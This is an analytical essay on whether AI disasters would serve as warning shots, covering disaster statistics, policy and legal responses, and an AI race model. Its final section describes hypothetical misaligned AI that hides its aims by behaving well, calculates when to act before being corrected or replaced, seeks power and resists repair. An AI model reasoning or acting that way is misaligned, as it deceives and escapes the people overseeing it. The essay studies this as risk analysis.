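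A first AI disaster that killed 10,000 people would be among the deadliest technological accidents on record, and governments might respond faster than they did to smog or steamboats. They would have little room for delay within the three-year window in the study's question. The United States passed a new law about eight months after Elixir Sulfanilamide, while Britain took three years and seven months to pass one after the London smog.

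## Whether a larger second disaster shows rising danger

A second disaster can be far larger than the first even if the technology has not become more dangerous. If two disasters are independent and the odds of each size are the same both times, the second will be larger half the time.

How often a second disaster will be much larger than the first depends on how widely sizes vary. No adult is ten times as tall as another, but many kinds of disaster have a heavy tail, which means that events many times larger than a typical one are rare but do happen. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights had the same average as now but a heavy tail. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.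 Someone watching them pass in random order could see thousands of tiny people and then a giant, even though the population had not changed.

### The chance of a pair under constant danger

The tail exponent, a, measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. In a power law, the simplest heavy-tailed pattern, a disaster that passes one threshold has a 10^(−a) chance of also passing a threshold ten times as high.

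Suppose disasters above the lower threshold happen independently, at an average rate of r per year. Disasters above the higher threshold then happen at a rate of r × 10^(−a) per year, and the chance of at least one in the three years after a first disaster is

1 − exp(−3 × r × 10^(−a))

Here exp(−x) is the chance that no event happens in a period that has x events on average.

| Tail exponent | Chance that a disaster above the lower threshold also passes the higher one | Chance of a higher-threshold disaster within three years, if r = 0.1 | The same, if r = 1 |
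|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 9% | 61% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 1% | 9% |

If the exponent is 1 and a disaster happens every ten years, a pair would be surprising. But if one happens every year, about a quarter of them would be followed within three years by one above the higher threshold, even if the danger never changed.

These figures, like the 2023 study's question, concern thresholds. With an exponent of 1, the next disaster has a 10% chance of passing the higher threshold. It has only a 5% chance of being ten times as large as the last disaster, because the last one may have been well above the lower threshold.

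Nobody can measure r or a for AI disasters of this size, because there haven't been any. If the first came at the end of 2028, six years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a crude estimate of r would be one in six per year. The chance of a higher-threshold disaster in the next three years would then be about 2% with an exponent of 1.5, 5% with an exponent of 1, and 15% with an exponent of 0.5. One event gives a very poor estimate of a rate, so the true chance could easily be several times higher or lower.

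### Tail exponents in other fields

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes a standard way to estimate the exponent from the largest events in a record. Researchers divide each event's size by a high threshold, take the natural logarithm, average the results, and divide 1 by that average. Many of the estimates collected in the paper are below 1, including those for nuclear accidents and cyber losses. With an exponent that low, the average size of a disaster never stabilizes as records grow longer, because a single new event can outweigh most of the earlier ones.

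*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 nuclear power accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimates the cost of each, counting every death as $6 million. For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the estimated exponent is about 0.55. Such accidents happen about once a year worldwide. The formula therefore gives each one a 57% chance of being followed within three years by an accident costing at least $200 million, even if the danger stays constant.

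The exponent changed less between versions of the paper than some of the other results did. The 2015 version gave a 50% chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In the journal version, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) changed the period to 60 to 150 years.

"Dragon kings" are events so large that they seem to have a different mechanism from smaller ones. The four largest radiation releases, which include Chernobyl and Fukushima, are well above the sizes one would expect from the smaller releases, possibly because a nuclear accident becomes uncontrollable past a certain point. The evidence for dragon kings is weaker when accidents are measured by cost. If AI accidents also become uncontrollable past some point, the small ones will be a poor guide to how bad the largest could be.

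Terrorist attacks have a lighter tail. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimated an exponent of about 1.4 from 547 attacks since 1968 that each killed at least 12 people. (They report it as 2.38, using a convention that adds one.) An attack that exceeds a given death toll therefore has about a 4% chance of exceeding ten times that toll.

The terrorist attack on New York on September 11, 2001, killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack, but an attack that large was not very unlikely given the others on record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) removed it from the data, repeatedly resampled the remaining attacks and fitted several kinds of curve. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. The lowest estimate came from a log-normal curve, which can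 look much like a power law over the recorded range but gives very large attacks a lower probability. There was not enough data to tell which curve was right.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) notes that the power law did not hold once researchers divided the attacks by region or tactic. Likewise, a single exponent for all AI harms might fit neither car crashes nor cyberattacks. White (2013), discussing Clauset and Woodard's paper, cites research in which one attack temporarily raises the chance of more. When events cluster in time like this, the formula understates how often pairs occur, and a pair may reflect a few bad years more than a lasting rise.

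Cyber losses are the closest match to the damage thresholds in the AI question. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 24 cyber events in 30 years that each cost at least $1 billion and compares them with smaller events from insurance claims, using the number of victims to estimate losses. It finds that events become five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which is an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85.

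At 0.8 events a year, the chance that a $10 billion event follows a $1 billion one within three years is 29% to 38%. An exponent of 0.6, at the low end of the cyber estimates that Chen and Wang report, would raise the chance to 45%. NotPetya could therefore have followed WannaCry without any rise in danger. If AI caused only a tenth of such events, the chance that a $10 billion AI-caused event follows a $1 billion AI-caused one within three years would be 3% to 5%.

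### Evidence of a high risk or a rising one

Two disasters can be strong evidence that a technology is more dangerous than people thought without being evidence that the danger is growing. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that AI disasters above the lower threshold happen about once a century, and gives a 1% chance that they happen about once every two years. The rate is constant in both cases, and the tail exponent is 1.

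| What has happened | Chance that disasters are common |
|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 1% |
| A first disaster within four years | 18% |
| The first, then another above the lower threshold within three years | 85% |
| The first, then another above the higher threshold within three years | 91% |

The forecaster ends up far more worried, although neither hypothesis involves rising danger. Most of the change comes from the second disaster happening at all, and its size adds only six points.

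The size can matter more to someone who is unsure how heavy the tail is. A disaster above the lower threshold is ten times as likely to pass the higher one with a tail exponent of 0.5 as with an exponent of 1.5. A very large second disaster should therefore make that person think still larger ones are more likely. So the skeptics could have raised their estimates thirteenfold without believing in a trend, by reasoning that a pair would show AI disasters to be more common, or potentially much larger, than they had assumed.

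The two disasters would show that danger is rising only if they were much more likely under rising danger than under constant danger. With an exponent of 1 and a disaster every ten years, a tenfold rise in the rate after the first disaster would increase the chance of a second one above the higher threshold from 3% to 26%. After seeing that second disaster, a forecaster would put the odds of such a rise almost nine times as high as before. If disasters were already happening every year, the same tenfold rise would increase the chance from 26% to 95%, and the forecaster's odds would rise less than fourfold.

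### Famous pairs and forgotten accidents

People remember the early leaks at Bhopal because a disaster followed. After a major accident, investigators search the records for warnings and usually find some, but hardly anyone writes about leaks that didn't lead to a disaster.

Suppose there are 1,000 small accidents, and 30 of them lead to an accident at least ten times as large within three years. Historians write about all 30 but only ten of the other 970. Someone who relied on those histories would think that 75% of small accidents escalate, when the true figure is 3%.

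To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to list all first accidents above a threshold, regardless of what followed, and track each one for the full three years. They should include accidents involving products that companies or governments then withdrew. Because a withdrawn product can't have a second accident, a low rate of escalation might partly reflect good responses. Clauset and Woodard similarly note that the record of terrorism already includes the effects of past efforts to prevent attacks.

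Searching many technologies for pairs creates a further bias. If 20 technologies each have an independent 3% chance of producing a pair, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will. This bias mostly doesn't affect the forecasting question, because the organizers chose AI and set the thresholds in advance. Some bias remains because a pair of AI disasters could qualify through deaths or damage, and could involve accidents or attacks.

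### Tests for a real trend

One test is whether disasters are becoming more frequent relative to how much people use the technology. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette divided the number of costly nuclear accidents by the number of operating reactors. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and then stayed roughly level.

The choice of denominator can create a trend by itself. Clauset warns in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that dividing war deaths by world population nearly always makes war appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. Dividing AI harms by the number of chatbot queries could mislead in the same way. Miles driven is a sensible denominator for car crashes, and a sensible one for accidents with AI agents might be the hours they work unsupervised on systems where a mistake could do great damage.

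Disasters can become more common as use grows, even if the risk per use stays constant. The number of deadly terrorist attacks recorded worldwide rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%, so there were far more of these severe attacks. If use of AI grew tenfold and nothing else changed, r could rise from 0.1 to 1, which would raise the chance of a sequel from 3% to 26%. The public would be in more danger even though the technology was no less safe.

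Researchers can also test whether the distribution of sizes has changed. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost of a nuclear accident above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the difference.

Studies of data breaches show how hard it can be to establish that disasters are getting larger. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, examined 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. The number per year was steady, but the tail exponent of the size distribution fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means the largest breaches were growing relative to the rest. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy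 tails*, analyzed 2,253 American breaches of all sizes from about the same period and found no increase in size or frequency. They concluded that heavy tails could explain the apparent surge. The two results may be compatible, because Edwards and colleagues tested whether breaches in general had grown, and a tail can become heavier without changing the size of the typical breach.

Two disasters are far too few for this test. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. To distinguish an exponent of 1 from one of 0.7 with even moderate confidence, researchers would need about 65 events before the change and 65 after it. Wars show how long it can take to gather enough evidence. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but Clauset found that a constant process would produce such a cluster about 11% of the time. The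 relative peace since 1940 would have to last until about 2100 to be statistically convincing evidence of a change.

Near misses provide more data on risk than disasters alone. Commercial nuclear plants have had only five core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, too few to show whether the plants are becoming safer. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, therefore used near misses at American plants. For each near miss, they took the estimated probability that further failures would have led to core damage. They then added up these probabilities and divided the total by the years of operation. The result fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island.

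The method depends on good estimates of how close each event came to disaster, and minor events are not always a reliable guide to serious ones. *Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants* (2022) found that the correlation between minor and serious events varied across six databases. For AI, a comparable record might include every case in which an agent gained access it should not have had, with an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had stopped it.

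When there are only two disasters, their causes are more informative than their sizes. If they share a cause, the second was not independent of the first, and whatever produced the first was still present. If people thought they had fixed the problem, the second disaster is also evidence that the fix failed. Suppose a developer's repair would cut the yearly chance of a repeat from 20% to 1% if it worked, and an observer is 90% confident that it did. A repeat within a year, whatever its size, should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the repair failed from 10% to 69%.

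## How governments and developers respond to disasters

A disaster makes the next one less likely only if people respond well, which takes five steps. People must notice the disaster and agree on its cause, someone must have a workable proposal ready, a government or company must have the power to adopt it, and someone must then enforce it. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous ones had, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Nobody knows the real chances for AI, but a response can fail even when no single step looks difficult.

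### From attention to law

The political scientist John Kingdon thought that public problems, policy proposals and political moods develop largely independently. A new law becomes possible when someone brings all three together during a "policy window", which a disaster can open and which usually closes soon. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, reserves the term "focusing event" for something sudden, rare and harmful that happens at a definite time and place, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. An AI-run cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would probably qualify, but thousands of deaths over several years from bad medical advice from AI would not.

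Birkland used to argue that disasters teach people about the real problem. He now thinks that is incomplete, because a large event becomes a symbol and each side gives it whatever meaning suits its goals. In his view, disasters can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but they do not create new policies by themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while the United States kept most of its own running.

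A disaster can attract a lot of attention without producing the change that many people expect, as American gun laws show. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that state legislators introduce 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Deadlier shootings have larger effects, according to The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*, although mass shootings account for less than 1% of gun deaths. The shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening restrictions, but the number loosening them doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature.

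Something similar could happen after an AI disaster. Some politicians would want to slow AI down, while others would want the police and the army to have better AI than the attackers.

Natural disasters do not reliably improve policy either. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the disasters that 85 countries suffered from 2007 to 2011 with changes in their safety policies over the following four years. Governments had graded their own progress on 22 measures from 1 to 5. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the others and, if anything, improved slightly less. Chile and Japan both had far more deaths than usual, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the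 study while Japan reported almost none.

This is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. Governments may rate themselves too generously, and the study measured each country's disasters against its own past. Australia's death toll, for example, counted as nearly three times its normal level because storms and floods killed 21 people. The study therefore mostly shows that a worse year than usual for a familiar danger doesn't change much. An AI system that killed 10,000 people would be new to any government.

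Governments can also respond energetically to the wrong danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rebuilt much of its emergency management with a focus on terrorism. It then appeared unable to cope with Hurricane Katrina in 2005 (Birkland 2009).

If terrorists used a published AI model to design a disease, governments might sensibly restrict such models and check who orders custom DNA, but neither measure would do much about an AI system that escaped its developer's control. If the model were Chinese, American politicians might even conclude that their country should build stronger AI faster. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people's existing beliefs largely determine what they learn from an event, and that earlier AI warning shots achieved little because even experts disagreed about what was happening. If this is right, the lesson people draw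 from a disaster will depend heavily on what they had already heard about AI.

### Whether an AI disaster would be enough

Nate Soares published *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* in October 2022, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI. The post started a long online argument, and much of the case for optimism came from the replies. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy listed cases in which governments had acted sensibly or at least strongly, including the response to September 11, the Y2K repairs, and the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. The commenter thought governments were more likely to act when harm is sudden, when it threatens the decision-makers personally, and when they already have options to choose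 from.

Others expected companies to change first. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah said their hopes for a warning shot had never depended mainly on governments. Shah thought a warning shot would show that the risk was real, which would lead to more safety research and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safeguards. Companies could adopt these within weeks, without waiting for legislation.

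Soares based his view on the response to COVID-19. Writing as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he treated the pandemic as a practice run for AI. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments still funded gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or contagious to study them. Soares thought this research should have been far easier to stop than AI because only a few researchers wanted to do it, governments were often paying for it, and no large industry backed it. Despite what he called a valiant effort, advocates for stopping the research had achieved "approximately nothing".

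He had some sympathy for the reply that governments would listen better once worried advisers had become more senior. But he wanted to know why those advisers should be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

According to a commenter who had looked into one of the failures, President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but negotiators dropped the money. Its supporters had enough influence to get it onto the agenda but not to protect it from competing interests. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and a ready proposal, but the politics were unfavorable.

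Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that COVID was a single example, and that governments can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one. He thought there was still perhaps a 10% chance of a sane government response to AI. Other commenters suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and had the power to pressure them. Another commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them, such as chemical weapons, which turned out to be of little use in modern war. That condition doesn't hold for advanced AI, which many people want.

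Later events in Soares's example support both sides. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending new rules. So the pandemic contributed to the kind of restriction Soares had wanted, though in one country and more than five years after the outbreak began. A response that slow would come too late to prevent a second AI disaster within the study's three-year window.

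Two people who replied to Soares gave numerical estimates. One of them, the forecaster Eli Lifland, estimated the chance that warning shots would turn a future otherwise heading for catastrophe into a good one.

| Step, given the ones before | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People worried about AI have a good plan for reacting to it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
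| The plan makes the difference between catastrophe and a good future | 5% |
| All four | 0.66% |

Most of the pessimism comes from the last step, whether a good plan would work. Lifland thought there was about an 18% chance that someone would carry out a good plan after a warning shot, but he expected even a good plan to prevent only one in 20 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. On his numbers, a warning shot would therefore prevent less than 1% of catastrophes. In the earlier example of a forecaster at 25%, the two disasters counted as good news only if the response removed at least about a third of the risk. Someone who shared Lifland's view of the response should therefore find them alarming.

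Thomas Larsen was far more hopeful. He thought a warning shot had less than a 10% chance of happening. If one did happen, he saw an 80% chance that AI developers and others would put much more effort into safety and be more cautious about making AI more powerful. He gave that shift a 70% chance of being enough, which implies a 56% chance of a good outcome after a warning shot. The figure isn't directly comparable with Lifland's, because some of those futures would have gone well anyway. Larsen expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to safety research, and another commenter, habryka, offered to bet against him.

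Larsen and Lifland both said their estimates were quick guesses, but the estimates show where they disagreed. Larsen was counting on frightened AI researchers to change course and thought more safety research would probably work, while Lifland doubted that even a well-executed plan could make much difference.

People can improve Lifland's second step before anything happens. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide in advance what counts as an incident and prepare a safety case before they release a leading model. After an incident, they would promptly notify a government agency, which would contain it. The agency could then examine the AI system closely and use what it learned to strengthen defenses. The proposal is better suited to a first incident than to a worldwide halt. For a halt, Barnett and Scher (2025),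 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. But they say researchers still have to work out a suitable emergency plan, including how to learn the right lessons from an emergency.

### A race that a warning shot might not slow

Even a frightened government may believe that stopping AI development is too risky. Tan (2026) models this worry mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and concludes that a warning shot by itself would change little and could even speed up the race.

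In the model, two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the mental work people can. The prize is worth V, and S is the share of it that goes to whichever country comes second. Deploying costs I. The AI turns out to be safe with probability π. If it is not safe, it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are

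Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country rushes to deploy once leading pays better than following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. The two payoffs are equal when

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D has no effect on this threshold. Nuclear deterrence is different, because a country that refrains from attacking can usually avoid the war. The worse the war would be, the more reason it has to refrain. In Tan's race, holding back gives a country no protection from its rival's mistake.

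For example, let I be 10, D be 100 and π be 80%, and suppose second place is worth nothing. Each country will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the expected benefit to the leader exceeds the expected cost only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. In the range between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If a warning shot doubles D, the upper limit rises to 62.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5, so the region grows.

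The race speeds up if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Deploying first then also keeps the AI it considers more dangerous out of use, a benefit that grows with D. The table uses Tan's formulas to show how various changes would affect the threshold in the example. A lower threshold means earlier deployment.

| Beliefs or rules | Prize at which a country deploys |
|---|---|
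| Both countries' AI 80% likely to be safe, D = 100 | 12.5 |
| The same, but D = 200 | 12.5 |
| Both 40% likely to be safe, D = 100 | 25 |
| Own AI 80%, rival's 78%, D = 100 | 10 |
| The same, but D = 200 | 7.5 |
| Own AI 80%, rival's 40%, D = 100 | Any value |
| Own AI 60%, rival's 78%, D = 100 | 46.7 |
| Both 80%, D = 100, leader liable for an extra 50 if its AI is unsafe | 25 |
| Both 80%, D = 100, second place gets a quarter of the prize | 25 |

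Tan's conclusion about warning shots assumes that they change only D, people's estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. This is odd, because most people already believe that losing control of a very powerful AI would be terrible. They disagree about how likely it is, and a disaster would be evidence about that. In Tan's formula, if both countries halve their estimate of the chance that their AI is safe, the threshold doubles and they wait longer. They wait because the leader is less likely to collect the prize, rather than out of concern about the catastrophe, but the delay would still leave more time for safety research.

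A country's response would also depend on whose AI caused the disaster. It would have more reason to hurry if it blamed its rival's AI. If its own AI were responsible and it came to think its rival's was safer, it would have a strong reason to hold back, and a larger D would then make it more cautious. But governments might not be honest about their own failures. China and the United States could each decide that the other's AI was the dangerous one, whatever the evidence showed.

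The model also assumes that if a country waits, its rival will deploy. Suppose the prize in the first example is worth 30. The leader then expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead than follow. But if neither deploys, neither loses anything. A country confident that its rival will wait should therefore wait too, and the larger D is, the more it gains by waiting. Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way.

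A disaster might interrupt a race that has already started if each government could see that the other was frightened. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that Chinese authorities now recognize AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters. Each government would also need a way to check that the other had stopped, since fear alone would not prove it. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would calm the race while both countries were far from the goal, but he expects a sprint near the end, when the country that is behind sees that it is about to lose.

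Tan's model also assumes that the two countries have no common authority and that the loser gets almost nothing. These assumptions fit companies badly, because two American developers answer to the same government, which could halt both at once, and coming second in a commercial market can still be very profitable. The model therefore works better as a warning about rivalry between the United States and China than as a prediction of how Anthropic or OpenAI would behave after a disaster at home.

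Tan thinks a warning shot could help if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require developers to post a bond, which they would forfeit if they deployed AI without an independent safety certificate, or they could make the winner share the prize. The liability would have to equal 2D to make the leader as cautious as would be best for the two countries together. Tan concedes that nobody could post a bond that large against global ruin, but a smaller one would still delay deployment.

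### What a first disaster would oblige anyone to do

Some rules already specify what must happen after a serious AI incident. Most of them require a report, and few require anyone to stop.

| Rule or policy | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a "catastrophic risk", or a death or injury caused by loss of control of a leading model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |
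| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A qualifying safety incident, on definitions close to California's | Notify the state within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, which can be a single death | Report without undue delay, with possible corrective measures |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 version | A model reaching "critical" capability, or a forecast that one will | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
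| Anthropic's policy as revised in February 2026 | Its leaders judging that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Delay development |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The lower damage threshold in the 2023 study is also $1 billion, but the study's death threshold is 10,000. The law covers only certain kinds of incident, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If an AI agent released a faulty software update like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage, it might do billions of dollars of damage without qualifying, because it would be a mistake rather than an attack.

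Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that an incident report under the law must describe the incident and indicate whether it involved a leading model. The state may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the attorney general can seek fines, but the law gives nobody a specific power to withdraw the model. According to Sidley Austin's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*, members of the public can also submit reports, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This secrecy would matter far more after a near miss than after a disaster that killed 10,000 people, because officials might know about the near miss for months before anyone outside government could demand action.

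New York moved toward California's approach before its law took effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 dropped that ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the 72-hour deadline and a new office to oversee large developers. The office will be part of the state's financial regulator, which has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York may therefore be able to tighten its requirements after a disaster without a new law.

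The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Companies that signed its voluntary code of practice agreed to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse. The Commission doesn't have to use these powers after a disaster, however large, and a recall in Europe couldn't stop people elsewhere from using the model.

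Company policies mostly depend on what a model can do in tests, so a disaster would not necessarily trigger them. If criminals killed people using a model that OpenAI had judged safe enough to release, the deaths might show that the tests had missed something, and the company might well withdraw the model. But OpenAI's framework would require it to halt development only if it concluded that a model had reached the framework's critical level or soon would. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Zhang and colleagues compared such policies with China's system for emergencies and found that the policies correspond to its prevention and monitoring phases, leaving response and recovery largely to others.

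Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a statement described in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported the narrower promise shown in the table. If a disaster convinced the company's leaders that the risk was significant, but they thought a rival was ahead, the promise would not require a delay. That is close to the behavior Tan's model predicts, in which only a country with a secure lead can risk being cautious.

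California's law gives these promises some force. A large developer must publish its safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million each time the developer violates it. But the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company under pressure after a disaster could therefore legally weaken its own conditions.

### Action without a disaster

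Both state laws passed without a mass-casualty AI event, and politicians proposed going further in 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It has not become law. In November, the British government said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) lists incident disclosure and independent checks among the plan's aims.

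People inside the companies prompted some of the attention. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. A resignation causes no deaths, so it does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But it has an advantage over a disaster, because the person resigning can say exactly which danger they have in mind, while the cause of a disaster may be disputed for months.

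If a first disaster happened in 2027, governments would have more proposals to choose from than they had in 2023. This makes a quick response more likely, since policy windows are short and bills take time to write, but not necessarily a good one. The American bill and the British compact would require very different things, and the proposal with the most support might have little to do with the disaster's cause.

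Early action would also leave less room for policy to improve after a later disaster. If AI killed 10,000 people in a country with strict rules, the government would already have taken some of the measures that a frightened public might otherwise have forced on it. A country with hardly any rules could improve its policy much more after the same disaster.

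## Catastrophe without earlier, smaller disasters

Most of the responses that people hope an AI disaster would provoke depend on one happening, and neither camp in the 2023 study thought that likely by 2030. The median concerned participant put the chance of a single AI disaster at 17%, and the median skeptic put it at 3%. Both camps thought an escalating pair of disasters was even less likely.

If no pair of escalating disasters occurred, neither group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would change much. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the skeptics' median would stay at 0.10% and the concerned group's would fall from 25% to 23.4%. Even that small fall may not be real, because anyone who would find a pair reassuring would have to become slightly more worried without one.

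### What the absence of disasters can show

A quiet decade is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous world would probably have been less quiet. The study's forecasts imply how much less quiet each camp expected it to be. Among futures that end in catastrophe, the share that include a pair by 2030 is

P(pair) × P(catastrophe | pair) / P(catastrophe)

For the concerned group's in-depth medians, that is 5% × 17% / 25%, or 3.4%. For the skeptics', it is 0.25% × 1.3% / 0.1%, or about 3.3%. Both groups therefore put about 97% of the risk in futures with no pair by 2030, although their estimates of its size differ 250-fold. These figures are rough because the medians come from different people. They also don't mean that anyone expected no warning at all, since a catastrophe in 2090 could follow disasters in the 2080s.

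The low chance of a pair also limits how reassuring its absence can be. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a pair at 5%. Even if a pair would make catastrophe certain, futures without a pair account for at least 20 of the 25 percentage points, so the estimate can't fall below about 21% (20/95) when no pair occurs.

The absence of disasters would be stronger evidence of safety if AI had had more time and opportunity to do harm. Thirty years without a disaster while AI ran power grids and laboratories would be much better evidence than four years in which it mostly wrote text and software. But even a long period without disasters would be weak evidence if the most dangerous systems were also the least likely to cause small ones.

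### Systems that would gain by waiting

Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, is one reason to expect a catastrophe without earlier, smaller disasters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith argues that a system able to make plans and understand the world would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. If people lost control of such a system, the harm would differ from that of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown because the system might try to stop people from repairing the damage.

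A system like that would have reason to avoid small disasters. Killing 10,000 people would alert everyone to the danger while leaving them able to shut the system down, so it would do better to behave well until it could succeed.

How long a misaligned AI system would wait before acting depends on what it expected to happen while it waited. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success if it acts now and a 50% chance if it acts in a year. Waiting is better unless there is more than a 90% chance that developers will replace or correct it first. Developers often replace their models within months, so a misaligned model might have little to gain by waiting unless it expected its successor to share its goals. A system that acted early would be more likely to fail where people could see it.

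Carlsmith's argument does leave room for partial failures. In the fourth of its six steps, misaligned systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage, which is 100 times the study's higher damage threshold. In the fifth, this grows until humanity has permanently lost power. He considers warning shots when asking whether people could correct the problem between those two steps. But the steps are logical stages and need not be years apart. Most of the first trillion dollars of damage might come in the week before humanity loses power. Carlsmith put the chance of all six steps by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

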